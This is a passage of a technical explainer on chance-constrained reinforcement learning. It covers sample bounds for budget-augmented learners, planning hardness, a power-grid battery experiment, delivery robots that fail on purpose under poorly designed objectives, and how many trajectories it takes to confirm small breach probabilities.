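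A computer can only store a finite table, so Lu and Yi round the costs, always in the direction that makes the constraint harder to meet. They choose a number of steps after which the remaining discounted cost can't exceed a small allowance, and subtract this allowance from the budget at the start. They then round the budget down to a grid and every cost up. A policy that stays within the rounded budget also stays within the real one. A safe policy may still fail the rounded test if its cost often falls just below d, and only a finer grid, not more data, can fix that.

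The transition probabilities are also unknown. For every state and action, the learner draws n next states and keeps all the distributions that could plausibly have produced them. Lu and Yi measure plausibility with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the observed frequencies, so a plausible distribution can include next states that haven't been sampled yet. For each table entry, the learner uses the plausible distribution that gives the highest breach probability. If the shortcut's crowding probability could be as high as 0.25, the entries 0.36 and 0.04 become 0.44 and 0.06.

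If the true distributions are all among the plausible ones, the breach probabilities in the table are never too low. This holds for every policy at once, including one the learner picks after looking at the data. Testing policies one by one would be far less efficient, since the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The same set of distributions also applies to every step and budget level, so, as in the derivation for OptCMDP, the number of levels doesn't affect how much data the learner needs.

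Finally, the learner considers the policies whose breach probability in the table is at most p − 3ρ/4, where ρ is a margin. It returns the one with the highest estimated reward, or "unresolved" if there are none.

### How much data this takes

With confidence at least 1 − δ, the returned policy satisfies the original chance constraint exactly. It also earns at least as much, up to ε and any planning error, as the best policy whose breach probability under the rounded test is at most p − ρ. For a fixed limit on the number of next states, this takes a total number of samples of order

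SA · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

up to logarithmic factors.

The two terms are the numbers of samples needed to get a good reward and to be certain of safety. The divergence between trajectories in the learner's model and real ones grows in proportion to the number of steps. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs between the two by at most order √(1/((1 − γ)n)). A breach is one such event, so estimating its probability to within ρ takes n of order 1/((1 − γ)ρ²). Total reward can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), which multiplies the error by that amount and the number of samples needed by its square.

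Lu and Yi also prove that no learner can do substantially better in the worst case. In their hard examples, each state has one safe action that keeps the agent in place slightly more often than the other actions do, and finding it takes the stated number of samples. A chance constraint is therefore harder to plan for than an ordinary reward, but the reward term is the same as in an MDP without constraints.

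Suppose S = 10, A = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a margin of 0.005 requires about 20 million samples, including 16 million for safety. The margin can't exceed p, so the sample count given by the formula grows quickly as p shrinks. At p = 5 in a million, it is at least 16 trillion. That figure may be too pessimistic, because the hard examples used to prove the lower bound have a breach probability of about 0.22. Rarer events have a smaller variance, which usually makes their probabilities easier to tell apart at a given margin.

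The earlier learner in *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Yi, Lu and Wu, 2025) needed many more samples. It estimates the transitions, simulates every deterministic policy that depends only on the state, and discards those that breach too often. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million such policies. Lu and Yi translate the old bound as S²A(1 − γ)⁻⁴(1/ε² + 1/ρ²). In the example, its safety term is 10,000 times larger than the new bound's. In its original form, the bound also depends on how close any policy's breach probability comes to p, and becomes infinite if any policy's breach probability is exactly p.

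### What the theorem assumes

The largest assumption is that the learner can request a sample of the next state for any state and action. Researchers call this a generative model, and a simulator is the usual example. The learner never has to run an episode, so it has no breaches of the kind the chance constraint limits, and the theorem doesn't count any.

A real robot has no such option. To learn what happens on a crowded route, it has to go there, and a bad outcome does just as much harm when the learner records it as a sample. The theorem limits how many samples the learner uses, but not how much harm it does while collecting them. Combining Lu and Yi's table with safe exploration from a known policy seems a natural next step, but it would need the kind of regret proof that is still missing.

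The theorem also assumes a known limit on the number of possible next states after an action, as in a grid where each move has a few outcomes. It assumes that the costs and rewards are known, that some policy satisfies the rounded constraint with margin ρ, and that the learner has a planner that finds the best certified policy in a chosen finite class. The theorem does not bound the planner's running time.

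A second algorithm by Lu and Yi works without the generative model and learns a randomised policy from whole trajectories. It follows the gradient of the breach probability, then tests the resulting policy on fresh trajectories. A policy that passes is safe with high confidence, but the optimisation may stop at one that is only locally good or that fails the test. This algorithm also does not limit breaches during training.

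### A battery on a power grid

Lu and Yi tested the table method on a simulation of the IEEE 14-bus network, a standard small model of a power grid. The agent charges and discharges a battery at one of the 14 connection points. There are 5 actions and 176 states, each a combination of the battery's charge, the time of day and the demand. The cost measures how badly power lines are overloaded, and the probability that its discounted total exceeds 0.30 must be at most 0.15.

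The baseline uses Markov tightening, which limits expected cost to pd, here 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. It can pick a policy at random before each trajectory, while the chance-constrained learner must choose a single policy. Both choose from the same 145 policies, and each sample size has 60 trials.

| Samples per state and action | Chance-constrained learner | Markov-tightened baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no policy | no policy |
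| 1,500 | a policy in 59 trials, reward 4.452 | no policy |
| 5,000 | the best safe policy in all 60, reward 4.464 | no policy |
| 20,000 | a policy in all 60 | a policy in all 60, mean reward 4.453 |
| 1,000,000 | not tested | mean reward 4.455 |

All 599 policies that the chance-constrained learner returned satisfied the constraint. The baseline needed over ten times as many samples to return a policy. Even with perfect knowledge, it could reach only 4.455.

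The gain in reward is only about 0.2%, so the experiment is better evidence for the saving in data. The 145 policies are simple rules based on charge, demand and price. None depends on the remaining budget, so the experiment doesn't test the main advantage of tracking it. In a smaller artificial task with a breach limit of 0.13, the difference was larger. With 8 million samples per state and action, the chance-constrained learner's reward was 4.40 and the baseline's was 3.91.

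### How hard is the planning?

Finding the best deterministic policy under a chance constraint is NP-hard even when the agent knows the environment and nothing in it is random. Lu and Yi prove this with the knapsack problem, in which a hiker chooses items of the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each step offers one item, and packing it earns its value as reward and adds its weight to a total that must not exceed the limit d. The breach probability is then either 0 or 1, so a policy satisfies the constraint exactly when the items it packs fit. An algorithm that finds the best such policy quickly would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly.

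Randomised policies are easier to optimise if the budget has few levels. The augmented problem is a CMDP, so a linear program over its occupancy measures finds the best policy that may randomise and react to the budget. With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, the program has 2,800 variables for 7 budget levels and about 200,000 for 502. The number of levels can grow exponentially with the number of digits in the costs, and the linear program grows with it.

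An optimal policy needs little randomness. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained* (2024) proves that some optimal policy randomizes between only two actions in each state, with the actions and their probabilities depending on the state. If even that much randomness is unacceptable, a designer could apply McMahan's polynomial-time approximation for deterministic policies to the augmented problem, since it covers expected-cost constraints.

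Having several constraints is a bigger obstacle, because each needs its own budget and the numbers of levels multiply. Three constraints with 502 levels each raise the number of variables from 200,000 to about 50 billion. Lu and Yi's data requirement hardly changes with the number of constraints, but their planner may need time proportional to the product of the numbers of levels.

A constraint needs no budget when failure means entering a forbidden state or not reaching a goal, because the ordinary state can record this. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) turns such a problem into a constrained MDP with the original states and actions. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) handles continuous systems by augmenting the state and adjusting a penalty offline, with neither a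 table nor a linear program. It proves that the method converges to a single deterministic policy that is optimal and satisfies the constraint. Earlier methods needed a mixture of policies or were safe only on average over the learning iterations.

### Budgets that the agent may never exceed

A designer who can't accept any breach can set p to zero. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the strictest version, in which the cost so far must stay within the budget at every step with probability 1. Checking every step matters when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels, because refuelling later can't help a car that has already run out.

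Their solution also tracks the accumulated cost. Starting from zero cost, it lists the combinations of state and cost that the agent can reach by taking only actions that can't immediately push the cost over the budget. It then removes all other actions. This leaves an ordinary MDP without a constraint, which any standard planning or learning algorithm can solve. The 8.55 policy for the robot with the shortcut is a solution of this kind.

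When the permitted probability p of exceeding the budget is zero, the agent doesn't need to randomize. If a policy never exceeds the budget, every action it might take is safe, so the agent can choose the best of them. When p is positive, randomizing may be the only way to use exactly the permitted probability.

This task is also NP-hard, even with one state and two actions, because the knapsack problem reduces to it. With two or more constraints, just finding a policy that satisfies them is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu's method is efficient when the costs have few digits. Otherwise, they show how to efficiently find a policy that earns at least the optimal reward but may slightly exceed the budget, provided no single cost is too large.

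Like the step-wise limits, a budget that holds with certainty would restrict the original robot to the long route. A learner also can't treat an estimated cost as exact, because the best reward can drop sharply after a slight change in a cost or in the budget, as McMahan and Zhu prove.

### When a chance constraint invites failure

A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding the budget, but not the size of the excess. After a breach, further cost has no effect on the constraint, so the robot with the shortcut would take it at every remaining step. A total cost of 9 counts the same as a total cost of 3.

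The agent may even fail on purpose. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulated a delivery robot that had to use as little energy as possible while keeping at least a 0.6 probability of reaching a target without entering a forbidden area. The standard solution minimises the average energy over all trajectories, including failed ones. Staying near the start uses hardly any energy, so the robot gave up on many deliveries and took a cautious route that used more energy on the others.

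To fix this, Schmid and colleagues minimise the energy of successful trajectories only. They add the energy used so far to the state, which turns this problem into a CMDP as well. Their method also has to ignore the successful trajectories that use the most energy, because otherwise the robot could lower its average energy use by crashing whenever a delivery needed too much. The table gives the average energy use in 1,000 simulated trajectories for each of four maps.

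| Map | Failed trajectories, standard | Failed trajectories, new method | Successful trajectories, standard | Successful trajectories, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

The figures for failed trajectories under the standard method are low because the robot had barely moved. With the new method, the robot failed while attempting a risky shortcut, and its successful trips used 1% to 24% less energy.

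This behaviour is easy to see when the permitted failure rate is 40%. With p = 0.01, a robot could give up on at most one delivery in a hundred, but if the failure is a crash, a designer would hardly want even that one to be deliberate. The problem comes from the objective rather than from the budget-augmented state, so any learner that satisfies the chance constraint perfectly can still have it. McMahan and Zhu similarly point out that in models where an episode ends when the budget runs out, the agent keeps the reward it has already earned, which encourages it to overspend.

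### Confirming a small breach probability

After learning, an inspector can test a policy by running it and counting breaches. If the breach probability were p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trajectories would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). For 95% confidence that the probability is below p, this chance has to be at most 0.05, which requires

n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

The inspector needs more trajectories if a breach occurs. The table shows how many are needed for 95% confidence when the inspector fixes the number in advance.

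| Breach probability p to confirm | Trajectories needed with no breach | With one breach | With two breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.000005 | 600,000 | 950,000 | 1.26 million |

The last row uses the earlier target, which gives a 95% chance of no breach in 10,000 episodes. A fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day would take two months to collect the 600,000 trajectories, all with the same policy and under the same conditions. If the designer changes the policy, the count starts again.

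A policy also needs a true breach probability far below p to pass reliably. At half of p, it has a 22% chance of completing 3/p trajectories without a breach. At a tenth of p, the chance is 74%, and it reaches 95% only at about a sixtieth of p.

When p is small, the choice of formula greatly affects how many trajectories a test needs. In one of their experiments, Lu and Yi used 602,267 fresh trajectories to confirm that a policy met a limit of 0.13. The policy had a breach in 12.6% of them, close to the limit, so the test had to be precise. Their general formula requires about 7.4/ρ² trajectories at 95% confidence. With ρ no larger than 5 in a million, that would be at least 300 billion, because the formula doesn't account for breaches being rare. Counting breach-free trajectories requires 500,000 times fewer.

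Even 600,000 trajectories is 60 times the run of 10,000 that the test is supposed to protect. If a breach can injure someone, the inspector would have to collect most of the trajectories in a simulator, and the result would depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces rare events.
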